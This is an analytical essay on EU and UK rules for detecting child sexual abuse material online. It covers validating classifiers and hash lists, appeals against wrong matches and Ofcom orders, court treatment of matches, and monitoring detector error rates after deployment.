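Regulation 2026/1881 allows voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028. The earlier temporary rules lapsed on 3 April 2026, after governments backed a two-year extension without changes and Parliament insisted on narrowing the scope. The head of Europol expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*, but reports to the German police barely fell. In July Parliament dropped its demand for judicial review in the temporary rules and asked only that they exclude encrypted messages, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. The Council accepted this on 23 July.

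Tar (2026) reported in *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* that by 29 June negotiators had reached compromises on almost everything in the permanent law except detection. In September the Council presidency, held by Ireland, noted that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. According to the German cable, the presidency reached compromises with Parliament's lead negotiator, Javier Zarzalejos, but the other groups' negotiators wouldn't support them. The presidency considered bringing in the leaders of the political groups instead, but has denied contacting them.

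The member states' ambassadors were due to vote on a new negotiating mandate on 2 December. Reuter confirmed that afternoon that they had met but did not report a result. The final round of talks is due on 8 December.

The institutions provisionally agreed in the spring to leave encrypted content out of the law, but a presidency paper leaked on 1 December has reopened the question. The German Bar Association warns that the presidency now wants to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could let companies scan messages on the user's device before encryption. The paper would also combine voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this "ridiculous", since Parliament had asked for targeted measures instead of mass scanning and would get both.

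Campaigners on the other side want a deal quickly. On the day of the ambassadors' meeting, the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" without one, according to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026). The charity has a point that the rules should be permanent, because companies won't invest much in detectors that may become unlawful. But the temporary rules weaken the case for accepting any terms to reach a deal on 8 December, because they keep the present scanning lawful for almost 16 months if the talks fail.

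### One standard or two

Wilde proposes that the law treat detection of known and new material separately, and that nobody deploy a detector for new material without a credible validation plan. The proposal reflects doubt that anyone can know a classifier's error rate on new material in advance. That doubt is largely justified for recall but much less so for false positives.

The case against the proposal is that new material often shows abuse that is still going on. Police may have found the child in a listed picture years ago. Removing the picture spares the survivor further humiliation, but a picture nobody has seen before may be the first sign of a child who is still living with the abuser. Supporters of scanning believe companies' reports are often the only way to uncover abuse, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026). If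 they are right, each month spent on validation could leave some children with their abusers. A law that made it easy to use matching and hard to use classifiers would also push companies towards finding old crimes.

The argument is serious, but the growth in new material complicates it. Reports of such material have risen more than 200-fold in three years, an increase EUbusiness attributes to the misuse of AI. Many of the new pictures may therefore be synthetic, and a synthetic picture doesn't lead police to a child in danger unless the offender made it from photographs of a real child. The increase makes hash lists less complete, so classifiers become more necessary. But a classifier that can't tell synthetic pictures from real ones will send police many reports that don't help them rescue anyone, while urgent reports wait in the same queue.

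The law could hold detection of new material and grooming to a separate standard without banning it. For known material, it could set a maximum false positive rate and require an audited list. For new material and grooming, it could require a measured upper limit on false alarms for the specific service, a test on material that police found after the developer stopped changing the classifier, and a date when the order ends unless the detector passes again. A judge could check these requirements without being a statistician, but nobody can check whether a detector is "sufficiently reliable".

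The delay would also do less harm than the objection implies, at least for now. Companies may keep voluntarily looking for new material and grooming in unencrypted messages until April 2028, so requiring validation before compulsory orders would not stop any detection already under way. Those companies' flags, checked by reviewers and reported separately for each technology as the law already requires, would provide much of the evidence for a validation plan.

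Parliament's current demand goes further than Wilde's, because it would exclude new material even when a judge has approved a search of a particular suspect. That seems a mistake, because illegal pictures are common enough in a targeted search for a mediocre classifier to be useful, and the suspect may have a child in the house.

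## Contesting a wrong match or a wrong order

Even a well-validated detector will flag some lawful content, and a regulator or judge will sometimes order the use of the wrong detector. The people harmed by these mistakes find it hard to prove them, because somebody else usually holds the matched picture, the threshold and the test results.

### A user whose content was removed

Section 21 of the Online Safety Act requires user-to-user services to accept complaints from users whose content they removed as illegal or whom they warned, suspended or banned over it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms more rights to contest such decisions.

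| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| What the user is told | No general duty to give reasons | The facts, the legal or contractual ground, and whether software was involved |
| Time to complain | Not fixed in the Act | At least six months |
| Who decides | The provider | The provider's qualified staff, not software alone |
| Outside review | A court | A certified settlement body, whose decision isn't binding, or a court |
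| Remedy | The provider restores the content or account | The same |

Knowing that software was involved helps a user argue that it made a mistake, but the platform doesn't have to say which hash list produced the match. If a lawful picture is listed by mistake, hundreds of people flagged for it may each think that a moderator made an error in their case alone.

The EU's settlement bodies normally decide within 90 days. They charge users little or nothing, and the platform pays if the user wins. This system suits disputes about satire or war footage, but it is much less useful for child abuse images, because a settlement body would probably need special permission to look at the picture. The complaint and settlement rules also exempt small companies and don't cover private messages, where much of the disputed scanning happens.

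Britain has no such bodies, although the Online Safety Act 2023 lets ministers require the largest services to use them. Ofcom's *Annex 5 draft technology notice guidance*, published for consultation in December 2024, explains that Ofcom regulates providers' systems rather than individual posts, so it will not rule on whether a family's picture should be restored. A user who loses an appeal can sue for breach of contract, but few people would do that over a photograph. Ofcom can enforce section 71 of the Act, which stops the largest services from acting against users except under their own terms. But section 71 still lets them remove illegal content, so it does little for someone whose lawful picture a provider has wrongly judged illegal.

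When Ofcom orders a service to use a detector, it may also require an effective complaints procedure for content the service takes down. For a search engine, website owners can use that procedure if their sites are removed from the results, but only if they are based in the UK. An archive of war footage run from Berlin, for example, couldn't use it even if the detector had caused the archive to be removed from search results in the UK.

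These procedures may soon matter to more people. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom announced strengthened rules that require sites and apps to do more against CSAM (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

### When the platform has also told the police

A platform that tells a user about a police report may warn an offender, who can then destroy evidence or threaten a child. That is a good reason to delay telling the user, but a much weaker reason never to tell someone whom the police have cleared.

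British data protection law lets companies and police withhold information if releasing it would prejudice an investigation. Only people who already suspect that a report exists would know to ask the police for the data held on them. If the police refuse, they can ask the Information Commissioner to check whether the refusal was lawful.

The European Commission's 2022 proposal would require a provider to tell the user about a report after three months, unless the EU Centre asked it to wait longer to protect an investigation. The notice would include the main content of the report, how the provider learned of the material and how to seek redress. This is a sensible default because the police would have to ask for any further delay.

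Waiting to tell users that they have been reported to the police doesn't achieve much if the platform closes their accounts at once, since a guilty user will guess why. An innocent user may appeal and win without knowing that the police already have the report. Restoring the account doesn't withdraw the report, so a platform that reverses its decision should tell the police as quickly as it reported the flag.

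### What makes human review a real check

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score, if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, review by a moderator who approves nearly everything the software flags does little to make the decision a human one.

Moderators' mistakes can affect many innocent people. In the earlier example, a detector on a family photo app flagged 90 illegal pictures and 1,000 lawful ones a day. If careful moderators confirm all 90 and wrongly confirm 2% of the lawful ones, they report 20 lawful pictures a day, or 18% of the total. If they rush and wrongly confirm 20%, they report 200, or 69% of the total. In both cases, the company could truthfully say that a person had checked every report.

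To check a flag properly, the moderator must look at the picture itself. For a perceptual match, the moderator should also be able to see the listed picture, or a reliable description of it, to judge whether the two are the same. The moderator needs enough time and must be able to reject the flag without a manager's approval.

Someone who did not make the first decision should decide the appeal, and should form a view before seeing that decision. The user should be able to explain the circumstances, since a second look at the same picture would not have helped the San Francisco father whom Google reported.

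Companies can test their moderators by mixing lawful pictures into the queue. If moderators wrongly confirm none of 300 such pictures, the rule of three puts their error rate at no more than about 1%, with 95% confidence. The pictures have to be difficult to judge, such as lawful pictures of children in a bath, because easy ones such as landscapes would make the error rate look too low.

The EU's 2021 rules on voluntary scanning required a person to confirm new material and suspected grooming before a company reported them to the police. They did not require this for known material, so a hash match could reach the police before anybody had looked at the file. If hash matching is as accurate as its supporters believe, a quick look would take companies little effort, because they would have few false matches to sort out.

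### A platform that receives an order

In Britain, the warning notice sets out Ofcom's reasons and evidence, the detector it is considering, and the parts of the service that would have to use it. Ofcom's draft guidance planned to include only a summary of the skilled person's report. Under the final guidance, the provider gets the full report with the warning, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*. The provider pays for the report, but Ofcom chooses the skilled person.

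The draft gives providers at least 20 working days to reply in a typical case. That is long enough to criticise a report but probably too short to test an unfamiliar detector, which the provider may not have a licence to use. A provider that wants to argue the error rate would be higher on its own service should ask for more time, which Ofcom says it may allow. It can also argue that the order would make it break another country's privacy law, which Ofcom has promised to consider before deciding.

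A senior member of Ofcom's staff then makes the decision. The Upper Tribunal, a court that hears appeals against public authorities, is the first independent body to examine it. Section 168 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the provider appeal without permission. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it considers whether Ofcom acted lawfully, rationally and fairly rather than simply making the decision again.

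Suppose Ofcom relied on a false positive rate of one in 100,000 from the accreditation file, and the provider measured one in 1,000 on its own users' pictures. If Ofcom ignored the provider's figure, the appeal should succeed. If Ofcom considered it and gave sensible reasons for preferring its own, the provider would have to show that the order interferes disproportionately with users' rights. British judges decide that question for themselves, though they give weight to the regulator's view. The provider's test results would therefore be its best evidence, and it would have to produce them when replying to the warning.

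If the provider wins, the tribunal quashes the notice and sends the matter back to Ofcom with any directions it thinks necessary. The tribunal can't rewrite the notice, for example by limiting the detector to public posts.

The Act doesn't automatically suspend a notice during an appeal under section 168. A provider that disobeys the notice risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so an encrypted messenger might have to start rebuilding its product while it argued that the order was unlawful. By contrast, under section 167, a service that contests its place in the Act's register of large services needn't meet the extra duties until the tribunal decides. Parliament should have extended this suspension to appeals against notices, at least for private messages, since a court can't restore the privacy users have lost.

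Other people with a sufficient interest, who could include a privacy group or a user of the service, can appeal if the tribunal gives permission. They will have three months to ask for it, according to the Tribunal Procedure Committee's *Reply to Consultation on possible amendments to the Tribunal Procedure (Upper Tribunal)* (2026). The committee, which writes the tribunal's rules, rejected Ofcom's suggestion of one month because outsiders need time to learn about a decision, take advice and find money.

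The committee also rejected Ofcom's proposal that the loser should pay the winner's costs. It was at first inclined to let the tribunal develop its own practice, but the organisations that replied warned that small companies and charities would be afraid to appeal. It kept the usual rule, under which a party pays the other side's costs only if it behaves unreasonably, because Ofcom can recover its legal costs through fees on the industry.

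To use this right, outsiders need to know what Ofcom decided. Under the draft guidance, Ofcom would publish a summary with enough information for an appeal, but not normally the whole notice. If the summary omits the detector's false positive rate, its threshold and the expected number of false alarms, outsiders would find it very hard to argue that the order is disproportionate. Ofcom could publish the false positive rate and the expected number of false alarms, and give the exact threshold to the appellant's expert in confidence, without helping offenders much.

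Under the European Commission's proposal, the provider and the users affected by a detection order could challenge it, but only in the courts of the country whose authority issued it. A user in Poland might therefore need a lawyer in Ireland, if the service had its European base there. If scanning stays voluntary, as the Council wants, there will be no order to challenge. Users would have to complain to the company or a data protection authority, or sue the company, after the scanning had begun.

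### A developer whose product fails

The Online Safety Act gives developers no right of appeal against an accreditation decision. Sections 167 and 168 list the decisions that can be appealed to the Upper Tribunal, and accreditation isn't among them. A rejected developer could still ask the High Court for judicial review, which is open to anyone with a sufficient interest in a public authority's decision, but the process is expensive and slow.

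Ofcom could create its own appeals process. In a feasibility study for Ofcom, the consultancy PUBLIC said appeals could be added after the first check of an application, the audit or a test. It pointed to an existing age-check scheme and Cyber Essentials, the British scheme for basic computer security, as models. Developers told PUBLIC that they wanted to see and challenge their scores before a final decision. Small companies worried that one mistake in their paperwork could exclude a good product.

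Developers have a strong case for being allowed to contest grades, because a single disputed grade can decide whether a product passes. Ofcom could limit the cost of appeals by letting developers correct factual errors and ask a second assessor, who hasn't seen the first grades, to regrade the disputed answers. It shouldn't let them submit new evidence during an appeal, because the audit could then go on indefinitely.

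Nobody has a comparable way to challenge a product that passed when it should have failed. Ofcom must list the technologies it accredits, but it does not have to publish their results. Some developers told PUBLIC they would welcome publication, while others feared readers would misunderstand the scores. Yet platforms that must use a product, and people whose content it flags, have a greater interest in those results than competing developers do.

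### What a match proves

A suspect faces the most serious consequences, and what the software's evidence is worth depends on the kind of detector.

| Evidence | What it shows | What may still be wrong | How a court can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash match | The file is identical to a listed one | The listed file may be lawful | Look at the file |
| Perceptual hash match | The file resembles a listed one closely enough to pass the threshold | The resemblance may be a coincidence, or the listed file may be lawful | Compare the two files |
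| Classifier score | The software rates the file as similar to its illegal training examples | The file may be lawful | Look at the file, with evidence about its context |

None of this shows who uploaded the file or what that person knew, and either can decide a case. In England and Wales, someone charged with possessing an indecent photograph of a child has a defence if they had not seen it and had no reason to suspect what it was. If an intruder used the account, its owner needs login records rather than an expert on hashing.

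At trial, the court can usually look at the picture instead of relying on the detector. The match matters more when police use it to justify a search at the start of a case, or when the file is gone and only a log entry remains. If one upload in a million is illegal and the detector finds them all, a false positive rate of one in a million makes half its matches wrong. At ICMEC's figure of one in 10 billion, only about one match in 10,000 is wrong. Nobody has independently confirmed such figures, so a court shouldn't treat a log entry alone as proof.

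### Opening a file that nobody has looked at

American courts have argued about this first stage for a decade. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, so police normally need a warrant to read private files, but it doesn't restrict private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court let federal agents re-examine a parcel that courier staff had already opened, because the agents could learn almost nothing new. Later courts had to decide whether the same reasoning applies when a company's software has matched a file but no employee has opened it.

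In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four pictures attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email unopened to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was acting as part of the government or as its agent, and that the analyst had searched further than AOL had. It didn't decide whether the result would have been the same if the analyst had opened only the matched picture.

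*United States v. Wilson* (2021) came closer to that question. Google had reported four pictures attached to Luke Wilson's emails. Its staff had earlier looked at matching pictures in other people's files, but nobody had opened these four. A police officer opened them without a warrant and described them in an application to search Wilson's home. Another federal appeals court held that opening them was unlawful because the officer learned what the pictures showed, while Google's report had only put them in a category. The court also held that a search of other people's files did not reduce Wilson's own rights, and it overturned his conviction. A Californian state court had approved the same warrantless search a year earlier.

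Some other federal appeals courts have disagreed. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the court allowed a detective to open files that PhotoDNA had matched, since this merely confirmed what the match already suggested. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the court accepted that a match made it virtually certain that the files were abuse images, because an employee had looked at the original pictures and Miller hadn't shown that the matching was unreliable. The court in *United States v. Maher* (2024) agreed with *Wilson* but still let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Ackerman's prosecutors eventually kept their evidence for the same reason.

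*Wilson* offers the better rule. Under *Miller*, the suspect's rights depend on an error rate that the suspect has to disprove, although Google holds nearly all the evidence about its own software. Under *Wilson*, police can still use a match to apply for a warrant, which usually delays them only a little. But a judge who reads only the words "hash match" can't tell an exact match from a loose perceptual one, so the application should state the type of match, whether anybody has looked at the file, and the best available false positive rate.

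### Getting error rates to the defence

Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that could reasonably weaken their case or help the defence. This should cover a poor test result in police files, but the company, the developer or the keeper of the hash list may be the only one who has such a result. The prosecutor can ask them for it, but the defence must first know enough about it to explain why it matters.

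Since 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The presumption became notorious after the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers on the basis of Horizon, its faulty accounting software. It also suits detectors badly, because a detector can work as designed and still flag lawful pictures. If its false positive rate is one in 100,000, it will flag about one in 100,000 lawful pictures, so evidence that it was working properly wouldn't show that a particular flag was right.

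American judges have a more suitable test for expert evidence, because under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) they consider a technique's known or potential error rate. But a prosecutor who can show the jury the picture needn't rely on the match at trial, so the court may never consider the detector's error rate.

### Secrecy and the right to challenge

Companies and authorities have good reasons to keep parts of a detector secret. Disclosure could help people evade it, and Google warned Ofcom that disclosure could also expose trade secrets and users' information. A hash list must stay secret because offenders could test their own pictures against it to learn which ones the police know.

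Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding information about software when a public authority relies on it. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled on police use of facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data, and the force had never checked the software for bias, either itself or through an independent party. The court understood the manufacturer's reasons but held that they didn't excuse the force from its own legal duty to look into possible bias. An authority that buys a detector should therefore secure the right to test it before signing the contract.

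Courts can deal with the remaining secrecy in several ways. The table compares three of them.

| | Closed expert access | Court-appointed tester | Published error summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the detector | The defence's expert, under a confidentiality order | A neutral laboratory | Nobody outside the developer and its assessor |
| What the defence gets | Answers to its own questions | A report on the questions the judge chose | General error rates |
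| Main strength | The expert looks for faults on the suspect's behalf | One test can serve many cases | Users and platforms can read it without going to court |
| Main weakness | Cost, and a shortage of suitable experts | The judge may ask the wrong questions | It can't settle whether one match is right |

Closed access has worked for other police software. In *United States v. Budziak* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the trial judge should have let the defence examine a program that the FBI used to find people sharing abuse images. In *United States v. Gonzales* (2019), an Arizona judge let a defence expert test a similar program under controlled conditions. These programs search file-sharing networks and don't classify pictures, but investigators objected to disclosure for the same reason: they feared that offenders would learn how to avoid detection.

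Most disputes about a single match can be settled without testing the detector. A court-approved expert who can compare the suspect's file with the listed picture will often have the answer within minutes, without needing to know how the hash is calculated. The detector needs testing mainly when the file is missing, when a search took place before anyone had looked at the file, or when the defence has evidence of a fault. A court-appointed tester is then the best first choice, provided that both sides can propose questions and the tester uses the version and threshold that produced the match. If the tester finds something odd, the judge can let the defence's expert examine the detector as well.

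The summary should be published before any dispute begins. Ofcom will hold a false positive rate for every product it accredits, but communications law generally forbids it to disclose information about a business without consent, with exceptions such as criminal proceedings. Ofcom could avoid this problem by requiring applicants to consent to publication of the error rates, the size of the tests and the version tested.

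Sometimes a prosecutor will refuse all access to a detector. In *R v H* (2004), the House of Lords set out the principle that if a trial can't be fair without disclosure, the prosecution must disclose the material or drop the case. A judge can apply it to a detector without deciding whether the software works. If the case depends on a match that nobody outside the prosecution may examine, the match shouldn't be used to convict.

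## Supervising a detector after deployment

Appeals and trials reveal a detector's mistakes one at a time, and only when somebody complains. A detector can also get worse without anyone complaining, because offenders change their methods, the developer updates the software, or the keeper of a hash list carelessly adds a batch of entries. Its pre-launch test results then no longer describe its performance. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom must review a notice to use accredited technology before it expires, which can be three years after the compliance deadline. Supervision has to be much more frequent than that to be useful.

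### What to watch

| What to count | What a sudden change may mean | Who has the records |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per million items scanned | The content, the threshold or the software has changed | The platform |
| Wrong flags in a random sample | Precision has changed, or the reviewers have | The platform or an auditor |
| Illegal items that users or police found first | The detector is missing more | The platform and police |
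| Upheld appeals | A faulty list entry or a bad update | The platform |
| Reports that police discard, and cases that fail in court | Platforms are reporting lawful content or the wrong people | Police and prosecutors |
| Versions of the software and the hash list | Often the explanation for the other changes | The developer and the list's keeper |

Misses are the hardest errors to monitor, since a random sample of unflagged items will almost never contain one. Illegal material found in other ways is more useful. If a platform removes 900 illegal pictures that its detector flagged and 100 that only users reported, the detector's recall was at most 90%, and it may have been much lower because there were probably others that nobody reported. The ratio also changes when users report more diligently, but a fall from 90% to 75% within a few months would be a good reason to investigate.

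Upheld appeals are too few to measure an error rate, but patterns in them can reveal a specific fault. If five people win appeals in one week over matches to the same list entry, the entry is probably wrong, and the platform should stop using it that day. To notice such patterns, the platform has to record the list entry, software version and threshold behind every flag.

Outcomes from police and courts take much longer. The developer may have replaced the software twice by the time a court rejects a match, so recording the version that made the match also shows which product the ruling concerns. The Act's chapter on these notices doesn't oblige the police to send Ofcom any outcomes, so Ofcom would need an agreement with the National Crime Agency to get them.

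### A monthly rule for wrong flags

If a detector had 90% precision in tests before launch and reviewers check 200 randomly chosen flags a month, they should expect to find 20 wrong ones. Chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about four, since the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2. The table uses the binomial distribution to compare three possible triggers for a review.

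| Wrong flags that start a review | Chance of a needless review in a month | Chance of at least one needless review in a year | Chance of noticing in one month that precision has fallen to 85% | The same for a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 or more | 44% | over 99% | 97% | over 99% |
| 28 or more | 4% | 41% | 68% | 99% |
| 31 or more | 1% | 11% | 45% | 96% |

A sensible trigger for a review is 31 wrong flags in a month's sample of 200. If precision is still 90%, this would cause a needless review about once in nine years. The trigger would nearly always detect a fall in precision to 80% within a month. It could easily miss a fall to 85% in any one month, but has a better than 80% chance of detecting it within three. If reviewers find 28 to 30 wrong flags, they should check another 200 flags from the same month. A detector that still has 90% precision has only a 4% chance of producing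 28 or more wrong flags in the second sample.

Ten or fewer wrong flags in a month should also raise questions, because chance alone would produce so few less than 1% of the time. The detector may have improved, but the platform may also have set a stricter threshold that misses more illegal content, or the reviewers may have started approving every flag.

As in the tests before launch, the reviewers should check uncorrected flags, and no moderator should review flags they handled. At one minute per flag, checking all 200 twice takes less than seven hours. A forum that gets only 20 flags a month can check every one, and the regulator can pool its results with those of similar services that use the same detector version and threshold.

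The regulator should write the trigger into the order before the detector starts running, because afterwards everyone involved will have reasons to explain away poor results. The regulator should also set a minimum precision for each service. One interviewee in PUBLIC's feasibility study for Ofcom thought 97% accuracy might be acceptable on a small service with active moderators but not on a large platform.

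### Finding the cause

A detector's precision can fall even if the software works exactly as before. A detector that makes 900 correct flags and 100 wrong ones a month has a precision of 90%. If half the offenders leave the service, it will make about 450 correct flags and still 100 wrong ones, and its precision will fall to 82%. Precision will fall by the same amount if a bad update doubles the wrong flags to 200 while the correct flags stay at 900.

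The monthly sample looks the same in both cases, but the detector produces 550 flags in total when the offenders have left and 1,100 after the bad update. The regulator should ask whether the order is still necessary in the first case, and the developer has to repair the software in the second.

Classifiers usually need regular retraining. One respondent reminded Ofcom that developers of machine learning tools expect "data drift and concept drift", meaning that the material changes or the patterns the model learned no longer indicate illegal content. In its draft standards, Ofcom expects developers to monitor and report any decline in performance, but doesn't specify how often or to whom.

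### Software updates and the length of accreditation

Retraining produces a new version, while the accreditation rests on evidence about the old one. PUBLIC described several ways to deal with this in its study for Ofcom:

- Ofcom could accredit a product for a fixed period. The proposal was four years, which is simple but long for software that may change every month.
- A major update or a performance problem could trigger a reassessment, while a short declaration might be enough for a minor update.
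- Accreditation could belong to one version. Ofcom would have to accredit a significantly updated version before ordering anyone to use it, while the old version would stay accredited until its period ended.

The developers and other organisations that PUBLIC interviewed broadly supported regular re-accreditation, but some thought a full reassessment every year would be too much for small companies. When Cyacomb asked which changes would take a product outside its accreditation, Ofcom replied that it would consider the effect of updates when it set up the scheme.

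Tying accreditation to a version makes the most sense, because a measured error rate applies only to the version tested. But a service under an order might then have to run outdated software while it waits for a new accreditation, which could take four to nine months. The National Crime Agency similarly warned Ofcom that accredited software could become obsolete if platforms update their own systems faster than the software's developer can respond.

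PUBLIC left open what counts as a "significant" update. The version number is a poor guide, because a small change to the threshold can alter more verdicts than a complete redesign of the interface. Running both versions on the same uploads and comparing their verdicts would be better. Suppose that, of a million uploads, the old version flags 1,000 and the new one 1,040, with 960 flagged by both. Reviewers then need to check only the 40 flags that the new version dropped and the 80 it added. If 30 of the dropped flags and 20 of the added ones were for lawful pictures, the new version finds 50 more illegal pictures and wrongly flags ten fewer lawful ones.

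The regulator could allow such an update immediately and require a full assessment of any update that did worse on either count. Hash lists change too often for this procedure, so a person could instead check the first few matches for each new entry before the software removes anything automatically.

Ofcom also has to fit the accreditation period to the length of its notices. If it orders a service to use a product two years into a four-year accreditation, a 36-month notice could outlast the accreditation by a year. The Online Safety Act's chapter on notices has no rule for this, so Ofcom should make each notice end when the accreditation does, unless the product has passed again.

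### Who can supervise

Ofcom has the strongest powers in Britain to supervise a deployed detector, because it can vary or revoke the notice that requires a provider to use one. When it reviews a notice, section 126 of the Online Safety Act requires it to consider how far the provider used the technology and how effectively. The section doesn't mention lawful content that the technology wrongly flagged, but Ofcom can hardly judge effectiveness properly without counting it.

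After the review, Ofcom can give the provider a further notice, also for up to 36 months. It has to consult the provider and weigh the matters in section 124 again, but it does not need a new skilled person's report or warning notice. Ofcom could therefore keep a detector running for six years based on an expert report written before the detector started running. It should commission a new report for every renewal.

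The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law and can order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully, but isn't responsible for checking whether a detector finds enough illegal content. Parliament can question ministers and Ofcom in public but depends on the figures they provide. Courts can quash an order or reject evidence, but only after somebody brings a case. An independent auditor would be the best body to draw the monthly sample, provided the company under supervision can't choose or dismiss the auditor.

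### When the state builds, approves and enforces

In Britain a minister publishes the accuracy standards. Ofcom writes the audit questions, decides on notices, reviews their results and may also assess the products. The Home Office has paid for several detectors, and the police, whose database supplies many of the hashes, receive the reports the detectors generate. If a developer applied for accreditation of a product the Home Office had paid for, another part of the government would have set the standards it had to meet.

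In its study for Ofcom, PUBLIC set out four ways to divide the work of accreditation. In one, an outside body would design the scheme and assess the products, with Ofcom approving the scheme. In another, Ofcom's staff would do everything. In the other two, Ofcom would own the scheme and outside assessors would grade the products. These two separate the roles best, because the assessors would not have written the rules and Ofcom would not grade detectors whose use it orders.

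PUBLIC recommended starting with mostly internal staff because this is quick and avoids complicated contracts. The developers it interviewed slightly preferred an active role for Ofcom, which they trusted as independent. Outside assessors may not be independent, because few organisations have the skills and many experts already work for large platforms or companies that sell detectors. In other schemes, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service checks the assessors, which would also help here.

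If Ofcom begins with its own staff, it could reduce the conflict of interest by separating the staff who accredit products from those who decide on notices. An authority that paid for a detector should have no say in its assessment. The outside auditor should receive police outcomes directly, because Ofcom and the police both have an interest in a detector they rely on. People who run other accreditation schemes told PUBLIC that formal channels for complaints and whistleblowers are valuable.

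A regulator may be reluctant to withdraw its own approval of a detector, especially if there is no replacement. If only one product of its kind is accredited, withdrawing its accreditation would leave every service ordered to use it without a detector. One respondent warned Ofcom that accreditation could create an oligopoly that raises prices and locks services into one supplier. Ofcom has promised to let providers choose between accredited products where more than one is suitable, so it has good reason to accredit at least two of each kind before it orders anyone to use them.

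### Ofcom's yearly report to Parliament

Section 128 of the Act requires Ofcom to publish a report each year on how it has used these powers, and on technology that meets the minimum standards or that developers are adapting to meet them. The minister lays the report before Parliament. The first report, Ofcom's *Annual report on notices to deal with terrorism content*, covered 2024.

In its report on 2025, Ofcom (2026) said that this part of the regime was not yet active and that it couldn't assess any technology. Much of the report describes the law. It also notes that Ofcom's consultation received more than 800 responses, 782 of them through an Open Rights Group campaign supporting end-to-end encryption. The report on 2026 will be the first to cover a year in which accuracy standards existed.

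Ofcom's reporting duty is too narrow to support real supervision. Ofcom could comply by listing its notices and the accredited products, without giving any error rates, upheld appeals or police outcomes. The largest services will have to publish their first transparency reports in 2027, according to A&O Shearman, but a small image host under an order may not have to publish one.

A useful public report would contain:

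- the number of orders in force, the kind of service each one covers and the date it ends
- who built, paid for, assessed and audited each detector
- the items scanned, flagged and rejected on review, for each technology
- the number of monthly samples that reached the trigger, and what the regulator did about them
- the software updates that changed verdicts, and the list entries that proved wrong
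- the appeals that users won, and how long they waited
- the reports that police discarded, with the reasons, and the people they searched and then cleared

These entries can omit thresholds and other details that would help offenders. If a sample reveals a weakness that offenders could exploit, Ofcom can delay publishing the details until the developer has corrected it.

### What the EU Centre would add

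The European Commission's 2022 proposal contains more detailed rules on supervision than the British Act.

| | British notices | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Longest order | 36 months | 24 months, or 12 for grooming |
| Check while the order runs | Ofcom's review before it ends | For longer orders, a report from the provider at least once, halfway through |
| Error rates | No specific duty to report them | The provider collects and reports them |
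| Police outcomes | No specific duty to report them | National authorities record what followed each report, including the reasons for taking no action |
| Yearly report | From Ofcom | From providers, national authorities and the EU Centre |

The duty to record police outcomes is the biggest improvement, because it would show why police took no action on a report. The EU Centre would also examine each report before forwarding it and tell the provider if a report was manifestly unfounded, and why. Before adding software to the list it offers providers, the Centre would have to ask its committee of technical experts and the European Data Protection Board for their opinions.

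The Centre would be checking the results of its own hash lists and software. If a list entry were wrong, its staff would be most likely to see the first false match and to decide whether it counted as an error. Someone outside the Centre should therefore check a sample of the reports it forwards and of those it rejects.

If the member states' governments succeed in deleting detection orders, the supervision attached to those orders would not apply to anything unless negotiators rewrote it for voluntary scanning.

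### When to suspend or end use

Switching a detector off also does harm. On the family photo app described earlier, where the detector finds 90 illegal pictures a day, a 30-day suspension would let 2,700 through. The response to a fault should therefore be proportionate to its seriousness.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers reject several matches to one list entry | Stop using the entry the same day |
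| The monthly sample contains 31 or more wrong flags | Have a person check every flag before any removal or police report, and start a review |
| The fault began with an update | Return to the previous version |
| Moderators can't keep up with the flags | Raise the threshold, and send no unchecked flags to the police |
| Someone may have tampered with the software or the list | Stop the detector until an outside auditor has examined it |
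| The developer misled the assessors | Withdraw the accreditation and revoke the notice |
| Repeated reviews fail to correct the fault, or the accreditation expires | End the order |

The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom a general power to vary or revoke a notice, which should be enough for all of these. The only ground for revocation it states is that the provider seems not to be complying, in which case Ofcom can serve a new notice. It doesn't mention a detector that fails although the provider has done everything right.

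A provider that switched off a malfunctioning detector before Ofcom replied would risk a fine. Each notice should therefore let the provider pause the detector for up to 14 days if the monthly sample reaches the trigger, as long as it tells Ofcom the same day and hands over the sample. A provider that simply disliked the order couldn't easily abuse this, because the auditor would have the same 200 flags and could recount the wrong ones.
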